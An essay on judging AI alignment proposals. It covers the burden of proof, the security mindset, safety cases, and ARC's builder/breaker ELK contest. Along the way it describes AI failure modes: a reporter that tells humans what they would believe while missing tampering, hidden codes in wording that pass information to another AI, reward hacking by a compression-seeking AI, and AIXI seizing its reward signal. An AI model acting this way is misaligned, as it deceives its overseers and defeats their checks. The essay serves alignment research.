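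It is easy to test whether an alignment critic, human or AI, is responding to a proposal's details or only to the name of its family. Someone could give the critic two versions of a proposal that differ only in whether the family's standard flaw is present. A critic who makes the same objection to both is responding to the name. Biswas and colleagues used a similar method to measure their system, planting errors in published papers and checking whether it found them, as one part of their evaluation.

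When researchers can try a proposal on a small model, an experiment may settle more than a review. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) has AI systems work on known alignment failures and compares their methods with ideas from human experts, who get up to eight hours to write up each one. If AI systems can do more of this work, there is less reason to judge a testable idea by how similar ideas have fared.

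### Could a rock do the critic's job?

The blogger Scott Alexander has written about rules of thumb that are almost always right but provide no information. In one of his examples, a security guard assumes that every noise is the wind. He is hardly ever wrong, but he will never detect a robber. Similarly, a critic who tells every proposer "this won't work" will hardly ever be wrong, but can't help anyone identify the proposals that would work.

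Alexander also worries that such rules create false confidence. Suppose a proposal has a 0.5% chance of working and three critics reject it. If they examined it independently, and each was four times as likely to reject a bad proposal as a good one, the chance falls to about 0.008%. If all three were only repeating what people say about the family, the chance should stay at 0.5%.

Zvi Mowshowitz defends the rock in *Rock is Strong*. He doubts that many of these rules are as accurate as Alexander supposes, because a rule's accuracy depends on where one draws the category's boundary. "Your perpetual motion machine does not work" is always right, but "Your ridiculous-sounding idea is wrong" is right much less often, and deciding which ideas count as ridiculous takes judgement. For a professional sceptic with one known mistake to have a 99.9% record, they would need to have debunked about a thousand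 ideas, which takes ten years at two a week.

Mowshowitz also thinks ignoring warnings can be the right policy. One of Alexander's examples is a doctor who tells every patient that it's nothing. Mowshowitz works out that she would see 160,000 patients in a career and miss perhaps two preventable deaths, while sparing a great many people needless tests and treatment. In another example, a weatherman never predicts hurricanes. If the other forecasters can't really predict them either, their warnings only keep ships in port. Mowshowitz makes an exception for extreme risks, including unsafe artificial general intelligence.

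The checking rule shows where Alexander and Mowshowitz disagree. In Alexander's story about the guard, C is small and d is high, since the guard only has to get up and look. In Mowshowitz's version of the hurricane story, d is close to zero, so checking is a waste even if C is small. Looking for a known flaw in an alignment proposal is usually more like the guard's job. For example, anyone who reads the description of a quantilizer can see that it doesn't always take the highest-scoring action. Predicting whether the whole proposal will work is more like forecasting hurricanes, and for that the family's record may be as good a guide as an expert's opinion.

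Mowshowitz adds that experts who repeat a rule at least confirm that the case belongs to the class the rule covers. With alignment proposals, this is true only if the experts checked whether the proposal meets the rule's condition.

### Were simple ideas dismissed too readily?

A related objection is that if a simple proposal worked, somebody would already have used it. One writer on alignment argued in 2023 that this reasoning was mistaken and that several recent advances had come from surprisingly simple methods. Many of these relied on *linear probes*, which read information out of a neural network by taking a weighted sum of its internal activity.

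In one example, researchers trained a network to predict moves in the board game Othello, then failed to find the state of the board with linear probes. Their probes looked for black and white pieces, but the network represented which pieces belonged to the player about to move. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, succeeded by probing for that instead, a small change that removed the single cause of the earlier failures.

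Another main example has held up less well. *Contrast-consistent search* is a way to find out what a language model takes to be true without telling it any answers. Researchers turn each question into two statements, one answering yes and the other no, and train a probe to give each a probability. The training rewards the probe for meeting two requirements:

1. The two probabilities add up to 1.
2. Neither is close to 0.5.

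A probe that tracks the truth meets both requirements, but so can many other probes. Suppose half the questions end with the word "banana" and the rest with "shed". A probe that gives "yes" a probability of 1 after "banana" and 0 after "shed", and does the reverse for "no", meets both requirements perfectly, whatever the correct answers are. When researchers added those two words to questions at random, the method often produced a probe that detected which word was present instead of which answer was true. Others have disputed how much this experiment shows, but the writer who had praised the method conceded that it hadn't been as successful as people had hoped.

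The argument's larger weakness is that it lists only successes. Six successes would be a rate of 30% out of 20 simple ideas, but 1% out of 600, the same rate the rule of succession gave for a family with 100 failures. The successes also met a lower standard than solving alignment, and the writer thought all the methods were still very far from what was needed.

The examples support running quick tests more than they support favoring simple ideas. Nearly all of them come from experimental work, where a researcher can often try a probe on an existing model in a few days. When C is that small, even a 1% chance of success can justify the attempt. Further experiments also exposed the problem with contrast-consistent search.

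## Who has to show what: the burden of proof between proposer and critic

For many alignment proposals, nobody can yet run an experiment that would show whether they work. The proposer says that nobody has refuted the idea, the critic says that nobody has shown it works, and both are right. They disagree about who has to do the next piece of work and what to believe until then.

### Burden and presumption

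A *burden of proof* is a duty to support a claim. If nobody meets it, the claim is not accepted. Walton (1988), in *Burden of Proof*, adds that the burden sets how strong an argument one side needs to persuade the other. A *presumption* is what people accept until someone meets the burden. Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century logician, thought the presumption favoured existing institutions and prevailing opinions, so anyone who wanted to change them had to give reasons.

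Whately also warned against taking on a burden that belongs to the other side. He compared this to an army that could have held its fort but marches out and loses in the open. In one of Walton's examples, a politician asks why the government is making "savage and unacceptable" cuts, and the government answers that it is doing its best to retrain people. The government thereby accepts the description of the cuts, which the politician should have had to defend. Proposers do this too. If a critic asks how prover-estimator debate will find hidden errors, a defender might list clever ways to find them. It would be better to reply that the estimator doesn't have to find them, and to ask the critic why it should.

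Lawyers distinguish two burdens. The *burden of production* is a duty to offer enough evidence to make an issue worth considering. The *burden of persuasion* falls on whoever loses if the issue is still in doubt at the end. In an English murder trial, the prosecution has the burden of persuasion. A defendant who claims self-defence only has to point to some evidence of it, such as a witness who saw the victim attack first. The prosecution must then disprove self-defence beyond reasonable doubt.

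The burden of proof also determines when it is reasonable to use an *argument from ignorance*, which concludes that a claim is false because nobody has proved it, or true because nobody has disproved it. In another of Walton's examples, a customer says that a dry cleaner lost her dress, but she has lost the receipt and the cleaner's books don't mention the dress. The judge rules for the cleaner because the customer had to prove that she handed over the dress, even though the cleaner hasn't proved that she didn't.

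### Four claims

People who argue about an alignment proposal may be defending any of four claims, each with its own burden.

| Claim | Who usually makes it | What that person has to show |
|---|---|---|
| This is worth studying | The proposer | Some reason to think that a known flaw is absent, or that the work would teach us something |
| This would work | The proposer | That one stated version does its job and has no fatal flaw |
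| This is safe to deploy | The developer | That this system is safe in this setting, with a confidence that matches the possible harm |
| This is doomed | The critic | A flaw that every version of the proposal must have |

A critic can also doubt the proposal without making any of these claims. Walton separates disputes in which each side defends a thesis from those in which one side only casts doubt on the other's. "I'm not convinced" needs far less support than "this can't work", but a critic can easily slip from the first to the second. A critic who says "nobody has shown that this works, so it's doomed" and a proposer who says "nobody has refuted this, so it works" are both arguing from ignorance, and the burden of proof doesn't justify either conclusion.

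Treating something as dangerous out of caution can be mistaken for evidence that it is dangerous. Walton describes a man who picks up a gun without knowing whether it is loaded. He should handle it as if it were, but his caution is not evidence that it is. Similarly, a developer should treat an untested AI as unsafe, but this is no reason to think that the training method has failed.

### "Assume that it fails"

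Yudkowsky takes the position, from computer security, that the proposer always has the burden of proof, because a clever enough opponent will find any flaw. *The Security Mindset* (Schneier 2008) describes a toy ant farm that comes with a card for ordering live ants. A friend of Bruce Schneier, the security expert, was surprised that anyone would mail ants. Schneier was more interested that the company would send them to any address a customer wrote on the card.

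Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (MIRI, 2017) uses a fictional dialogue to explain why such habits matter. Suppose a system accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10^2,400 different inputs, and 10^100 of them make it misbehave. A random input has about a 1 in 10^2,300 chance of being bad, so testing a billion random inputs per second would not find one before the end of the universe. Someone who understands the system and is looking for a bad input might still find one.

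Yudkowsky distinguishes the full *security mindset* from ordinary paranoia, which means imagining attacks and blocking each one. A programmer with ordinary paranoia might hide the file of users' passwords, then encrypt it and hide the key somewhere else. But an attacker who can read the hidden file can probably read the key too. A better solution is to store only a *one-way hash* of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. When a user types a password, the computer hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash. The system's security then no longer depends on the assumption that nobody can read the file. Yudkowsky wants the argument for a system's safety to rest on as few assumptions as possible, though he adds that two true assumptions are better than one false one.

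Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, an article in an online encyclopedia with much material on alignment, makes the comparison in terms of logic. A bridge builder needs one design that stands up. A cryptographer needs one design that survives every attack. If *d* stands for a design and *a* for an attack, or for any situation that might expose a flaw, the two general claims about a family of proposals are:

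- It can work: there is a *d* such that, for every *a*, *d* survives *a*.
- It is doomed: for every *d*, there is an *a* that breaks *d*.

Both claims contain "every", so both are hard to establish. Refuting a single fixed design is easier, because it takes only one successful attack.

Arbital recommends a "presumption of failure", under which researchers assume that every idea, including their own next one, is flawed until it has survived a sustained attack. It recommends this partly because of the record of past attempts and partly because inventors tend not to look hard for flaws in their own work. For example, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that an AI rewarded for compressing its sensory data would do science and make art. But such an AI could score far higher by building devices that send it encrypted strings of zeros and then reveal the key, since the data would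 look random at first and then compress to almost nothing.

Some people doubt that the comparison with computer security holds. In the discussion of *I believe the security mindset is inappropriate for AI*, one participant argues that ordinary programs are rigid systems with narrow targets, and that AI is different. Another points out that simple tricks beat Go programs that play better than any human. Yudkowsky's dialogue suggests judging each case less by whether there is an adversary than by *optimisation*, a systematic pressure that selects for the rare inputs on which a system fails. The presumption of failure is therefore strong for an AI that searches hard for high-scoring actions, and weaker for a quantilizer with a moderate q, which samples from fairly ordinary actions.

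Even when a proposal is presumed to fail, critics still have to say specifically what is wrong with it. Arbital suggests judging people who call themselves AI safety experts by their record of pinpointing structural flaws in proposals, preferably flaws they can demonstrate. Saying only that a proposal won't work would not add to that record.

### Safety cases

The presumption is most appropriate when a company wants to release a system. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its formal use to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. The burden of proof falls on a reactor's operator, who has to argue that it is safe, rather than on the neighbours. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends the same arrangement for the most capable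 AI systems, partly because an explicit argument helps other people spot gaps in the developer's reasoning.

AI companies have adopted some of this. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared companies' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they set conditions for halting development or deployment if safeguards are inadequate. Its template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), draws mainly on the EU's code of practice and includes safety reports on models and independent external assessors. In *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, Samadi reports that Google DeepMind's current framework uses safety cases, while Anthropic's relies on risk reports and external review, and Anthropic describes it as voluntary.

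The company that bears the burden of proof often decides whether it has met that burden. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* urged OpenAI to adopt measurable, externally enforceable thresholds and to remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group.

Feakins and colleagues object instead that researchers who write about safety cases for AI mostly treat them as arguments that a developer makes after building a system, on the grounds that tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not merely because the test flights didn't crash, and a proper safety case records those decisions from the start. The case for using safety cases in AI rests on their success in other industries, which Feakins and colleagues consider irrelevant unless the AI version keeps the techniques that made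 the others work.

People make the reverse of a misapplied class-level objection when they expect a new proposal to work because others in its class have, without checking whether it shares the cause of their success.

The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt worries that safety cases harm people's reasoning, and would rather developers focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that safety cases are for collecting evidence about risks. Greenblatt's worry still seems reasonable when a company writes a safety case at the last minute to justify a release it has already planned.

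A safety case is also stronger if it doesn't depend on every assumption being true. The forum post *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* suggests counting how many assumptions could fail before the argument collapses. Suppose there are three assumptions and three arguments for safety, each relying on a different pair of assumptions. If only one assumption is false, one argument still holds. If each assumption has an independent 95% chance of being true, the probability that a given argument holds is 0.95², or about 90%. The probability that at least one holds is 0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05, or about 99.3%. Most of this gain disappears if the assumptions tend to fail together, as with the hidden file and the hidden key.

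### "Name the step that fails"

According to a second position, anyone who calls a proposal doomed has to say where it breaks. Cryptography supports this position as well. MIRI and Arbital both ridicule Fast XOR, a cipher that amateurs keep reinventing. It combines the bits of a message with a password, repeated as often as necessary, by *exclusive or*. This operation, written ⊕, gives 0 if two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. Suppose the same stretch of key *k* covers two parts of the message, m₁ and m₂. An eavesdropper can combine the two encrypted parts:

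(m₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ k) = m₁ ⊕ m₂.

The key cancels out, and what remains is two pieces of ordinary language laid over each other, which an analyst can often separate.

The *one-time pad* combines a message with a key by exclusive or (XOR), and no amount of computing power can break it. Its key is random, as long as the message, and never used twice, so an attacker can't cancel it out, and every possible message of that length fits the encrypted text equally well. The drawback is that the two people must exchange a very long secret key beforehand. A critic who dismisses the one-time pad as "just XOR" is wrong, and would avoid the mistake by objecting to repeated keys instead, because they would then see that the one-time pad's key doesn't repeat.

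Experts may object that they can often tell that something will fail before they know where the flaw is. That may justify saying that a proposal will probably fail, but calling it "doomed" is a stronger claim.

A better objection is that many proposals are too vague for anyone to name a step in them. Arbital contrasts them with AIXI, a mathematical design for an agent that maximises a reward signal. When the researcher Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI would do best by seizing control of the signal, everyone could agree, because the design was fully specified. Someone proposing a vaguer scheme could have replied that they didn't mean that. It seems fair to expect a critic to name a step only after the proposer has described the steps. Until then, the critic can say that there is nothing definite to assess, which is a reason not to accept the proposal but doesn't refute it.

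### "It depends on the stakes and on who spoke last"

A third position is that the burden moves. It grows with the stakes, and each good reply passes it to the other side.

The part about stakes is easy to make precise. Let p be the probability that a proposal works, B the benefit of going ahead if it does, and H the harm of going ahead if it doesn't. Going ahead is worthwhile on average if pB is greater than (1 − p)H, which means that

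p > H / (B + H).

If a research project would waste one month of work if the idea fails and save 99 months if it succeeds, the project is worth doing as long as the idea has more than a 1% chance of working. If a failed deployment would do 999 times as much harm as a successful one would do good, deployment is worth it only if that chance exceeds 99.9%. A 5% chance is therefore more than enough to justify the research project but far too low to justify deployment.

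Both sides can abuse this formula by exaggerating the stakes. If H is the end of humanity, almost no evidence will be enough to justify deployment. A developer may answer that refusing to deploy also carries risks, since somebody else might release something worse. H and B should therefore measure the difference from what would otherwise happen, which nobody knows very well. If people wrongly believe that a proposal is doomed, they abandon something useful, so a critic needs more support for that claim when the line of research is promising.

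The idea that each reply moves the burden of proof is riskier, because it favors whoever replies most readily. Walton discusses a hunter who, when accused of cruelty, answers, "Why do you feed on the flesh of harmless cattle?" The critic now seems to have something to explain, although the hunter hasn't defended hunting. A proposer does much the same by answering every objection with "your own approach has that problem too".

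Law distinguishes the burden of production, which is the duty to offer evidence, from the burden of persuasion, which is the duty to convince. A relevant reply shifts the burden of production to the other side, as evidence of self-defence does in a murder trial, but the burden of persuasion stays with whoever made the claim. If a proposer explains why a standard objection doesn't apply, the critic has to answer the explanation or drop the objection. Even if the critic drops it, the proposer still has to show that the proposal works.

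### What "security mindset" asks for

An exchange on LessWrong about QACI shows how easily people defend different claims without noticing. QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval) is the researcher Tamsin Leake's plan for giving an AI a mathematically defined goal. Roughly, the AI would work out what a researcher would have written in reply if a particular file had contained a different question at a particular moment in the past, and the AI's goal would depend on the answers.

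One commenter complained that "clever schemes are doomed" was one of Scott Alexander's almost-always-right rules, and that it could stop people from checking whether and how each scheme fails. The commenter took security mindset to mean looking for flaws, not assuming that every plan is too hopeless to examine. Another replied that looking for flaws is only ordinary paranoia, and that security mindset is closer to needing "a really good reason to believe" that there are no flaws.

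The reply is closer to how Yudkowsky uses the term, but it doesn't contradict the complaint. The complaint is about the claim that QACI is doomed, which nobody can establish without examining the plan. The reply is about what someone would have to show before deploying it. Someone could accept both and think that QACI deserves a careful look but that nobody should build it yet.

The two commenters disagreed about whether QACI was worth studying. The complaining commenter thought that finding a goal that would lead to a good future would be real progress, even though nobody knows how to give an AI an arbitrary goal, and compared it to the progress made with quantilizers. The other respected Leake for trying but thought that producing flawed schemes doesn't teach researchers much about how to rule out flaws. According to a further comment, clever schemes have too many parts, each of which is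 an assumption that an adversary could exploit. Leake would have loved a plan with fewer parts but didn't expect to find one. Whether studying a flawed scheme teaches people anything is a question about how research makes progress, which a definition of security mindset can't settle.

### Builder and breaker

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a method that assigns the burden of proof one turn at a time. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) applies it to the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows. In the paper's example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. A *predictor* forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any series of actions, and people choose the actions whose forecasts look good. But some actions would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and their forecasts would look just as good. The predictor must somehow represent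 the tampering, since it correctly predicts the resulting picture. ARC wants to train a *reporter*, an added part that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

The *builder* proposes a way to train the reporter. The *breaker* describes a possible world in which this training produces a bad reporter. The builder can then challenge the breaker's story as implausible and ask for more detail. If the story remains plausible, the builder needs a new strategy.

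| Builder's strategy | Why the previous counterexample no longer works | Breaker's new counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Train on questions that people can answer confidently | | The reporter learns to say what a person watching the video would believe |
| Have a person secretly tamper with the vault and then label what happened | A person who only watched would miss some of the tampering | The reporter reasons as well as anyone could with human concepts, but misses attacks that no human understands |
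| Use AI assistants to teach people more science first | People now understand more kinds of attack | Training a network may uncover facts more cheaply than science does, so the predictor still knows more |
| Search for the model of the world that helps people predict best, and have them adopt it | People no longer depend on what science can find | The best model may have no concept of a diamond, so people can't use it to label anything |

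Each strategy is a variant of the previous one that avoids the last objection, and the breaker, who acts as the critic, may never dismiss it by saying "we've seen this kind of thing before". The breaker must also show that the reporter understood the question, that its answer was plainly wrong, and that the AI knew it was wrong. Both sides may leave out details, as mathematicians do in informal proofs, but they should be able to supply them if asked.

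At first the breaker tries to defeat a whole category of strategies with one counterexample. If that is difficult, the builder fills in more details to make the breaker's job easier. A class-level objection is therefore a legitimate way to start, provided that it applies to the whole category.

Breakers also make mistakes, and Christiano describes one of his own in *My research methodology*. His counterexample to the last strategy in the table had an AI that simulated the world atom by atom. The story was inconsistent because the computer running the simulation would have been part of the world it had to simulate. He fixed the story by having the AI use a less detailed model, and concluded that the objection still held.

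ARC rules out a strategy if it fails in even one plausible world, however unlikely. This standard suits the claim that a method is safe in every case, but outsiders can misread the results. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* describes a reader of the literature who concludes that researchers are sure AIs will seize control of their reward signals. The critic, or "breaker", claims only that training might produce such an AI and that the reward signal can't rule it out.

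One commenter on the post thought that even careful players would throw away promising ideas. The commenter suspected that a lightly trained AI that people reward for approaching diamonds might come to value diamonds, and wanted experiments on when this happens. The commenter expected a breaker to object that the AI might value the reward process instead, and the players to move on to strange and complicated schemes. The post's author replied that the builder can answer a counterexample with an argument like the commenter's, and that players who treat every counterexample as final are playing badly. The reply is right about the rules, but the commenter may still be right about how people tend to play.

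### What ARC did with 197 proposals

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited anyone to take the builder's role. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a strategy that handled all the counterexamples ARC had listed, so that the breaker would need a new one. Entrants didn't have to solve the problem. In terms of the four claims, ARC was paying for ideas worth studying. If several people sent in similar ideas, ARC could publish a new counterexample, which later entrants also had to handle.

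The first round of the Alignment Research Center's ELK contest drew 30 distinct proposals from 25 people, and eight people shared $70,000 (*ELK First Round Contest Winners*). Overall, the center received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, made up of 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. There was about one prize for every six proposals, and nobody won $50,000.

ARC sorted about 90% of the submissions into families and published a counterexample for each family. Some entrants proposed rewarding the reporter for answers that change with the predictor's internal state, because a reporter that only imitates a human viewer would give the same answers for a real diamond and a convincing fake. ARC replied that a reporter could earn this reward by varying its answers at random. Because ARC had already listed this counterexample, the best proposals in the family got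 only an honourable mention.

When variants within a family differed in a way that mattered, ARC answered them separately. Several people suggested letting the reporter see only a small part of the predictor's internal state.

- If the reporter chooses which part to read, it may need less information to guess what a human would believe than to find out what is true.
- If designers fix the part in advance, the reporter may miss the answer, since the predictor might store the same fact in different places on different occasions.
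- If designers choose the part at random, any selection large enough for honest answers may also be large enough for imitation.

Another family of proposals rewarded the reporter for answers that help a second AI. ARC objected that the reporter could hide a code in its choice of words. It considered this trick nearly always available, so proposals that the trick defeated got only an honourable mention. Some entrants blocked it by limiting the wording and checking the answers for consistency. To break these versions, ARC had to assume that the reporter could hide its code in facts that nobody could check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. ARC regarded this as a substantial extra assumption and gave those entrants prizes. The rule measures partial progress by how much more the critic has to assume.

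Sorting by family also led to what looks like a false dismissal. One entrant's system would learn how likely each internal state z of the predictor was, given a question Q and a correct answer A. To answer a new question, it would choose the A that maximises

P(A | Q) × P(z | Q, A),

which by Bayes' theorem is the most probable answer given the state. ARC had filed this with the proposals for helping a second AI. The entrant pointed out that hiding a code would gain this system nothing, because its training rewarded accurate probabilities and not passing information along. An ARC researcher admitted to having perhaps misunderstood, and then realised that they had been reading a different submission by the same person. The researcher agreed that the proposal seemed more promising than those that hidden codes defeat, and sketched a new counterexample. If the system notices tampering that a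 human would have missed, it may stop assuming that the human's answer is correct. The entrant disputed this at first and later withdrew the reply.

The objection to the family did not apply to the system, but another objection still did. They found this out only because the entrant could reply and the researcher was willing to look again. In the comments on *Prizes for ELK proposals*, another entrant posted some rough ideas that ARC thought its existing counterexamples covered, and asked ARC to explain why.

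ARC also warned against reading too much into a rejection. It had made many close judgement calls and had applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and some interesting ideas had not met the conditions for a prize.

### A division of duties

Most proposers don't have a research group paying people to find new counterexamples, but a cheaper division of the work keeps much of what made the contest fair:

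1. The proposer names the nearest relative that has failed, and says what difference should prevent the same failure.
2. The critic names the condition of the objection, and points to the place where the proposal meets it.
3. A reviewer who is short of time may decline the proposal without calling it refuted.

These duties concern only whether a standard objection applies. Someone who claims that a proposal would work must also defend one fixed version against every objection, and someone who wants to deploy it needs a safety case. The critic should still check a stated difference, because it can be wrong, as the definition of stability was in the first version of the debate theorem.

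Suppose a reviewer has ten hours to apply these duties to 200 mostly weak proposals, half of which name no relative. Declining those at 30 seconds each takes 50 minutes. Sorting the other 100 by the relative they name takes 200 minutes at two minutes each. This leaves 350 minutes, enough for 20 minutes on each of 17 proposals, which the checking rule can help the reviewer choose. The reviewer declines the remaining 83 without finding anything wrong with them, and says so.

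The weak point is that an AI needs only seconds to write a plausible paragraph about a failed relative and a crucial difference. A reviewer could ask for something harder to fake, such as a small worked example in which the relative fails and the variant doesn't. Bell's table of electron spins was such an example, and a reader can check it in a few minutes. A more basic problem is that if every reviewer declines to examine a proposal, its author is no better off than if somebody had refuted it. But a later reviewer with more time is more likely to read a proposal marked "not examined" than one marked "refuted".

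Suppose a newcomer announces a solution to alignment and says that it stands until an expert refutes it. The newcomer has the burden of persuasion because they are claiming that the proposal would work, and the experts' silence doesn't meet that burden. But an expert who answers "doomed" without reading the proposal has also taken on a burden and failed to meet it.

Newcomers often don't know the field well enough to name the failed proposal most similar to their own, but anyone who recognises the idea can name it for them in a sentence. The newcomer may then raise one trivial difference after another and demand an answer to each. The critic needs to answer only the differences that bear on the condition the objection depends on and that wouldn't equally excuse the proposals that failed. After that, a reviewer can decline to continue the exchange.

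Arbital quotes one such newcomer, Philip Zimmermann, who later wrote PGP, one of the best-known programs for encrypting email. In college in the early 1970s, he devised a cipher that added a stream of pseudorandom numbers to the message, and he believed no intelligence agency could break it. Years later he found the same scheme in several introductory textbooks, one of which included breaking it as a simple homework exercise.
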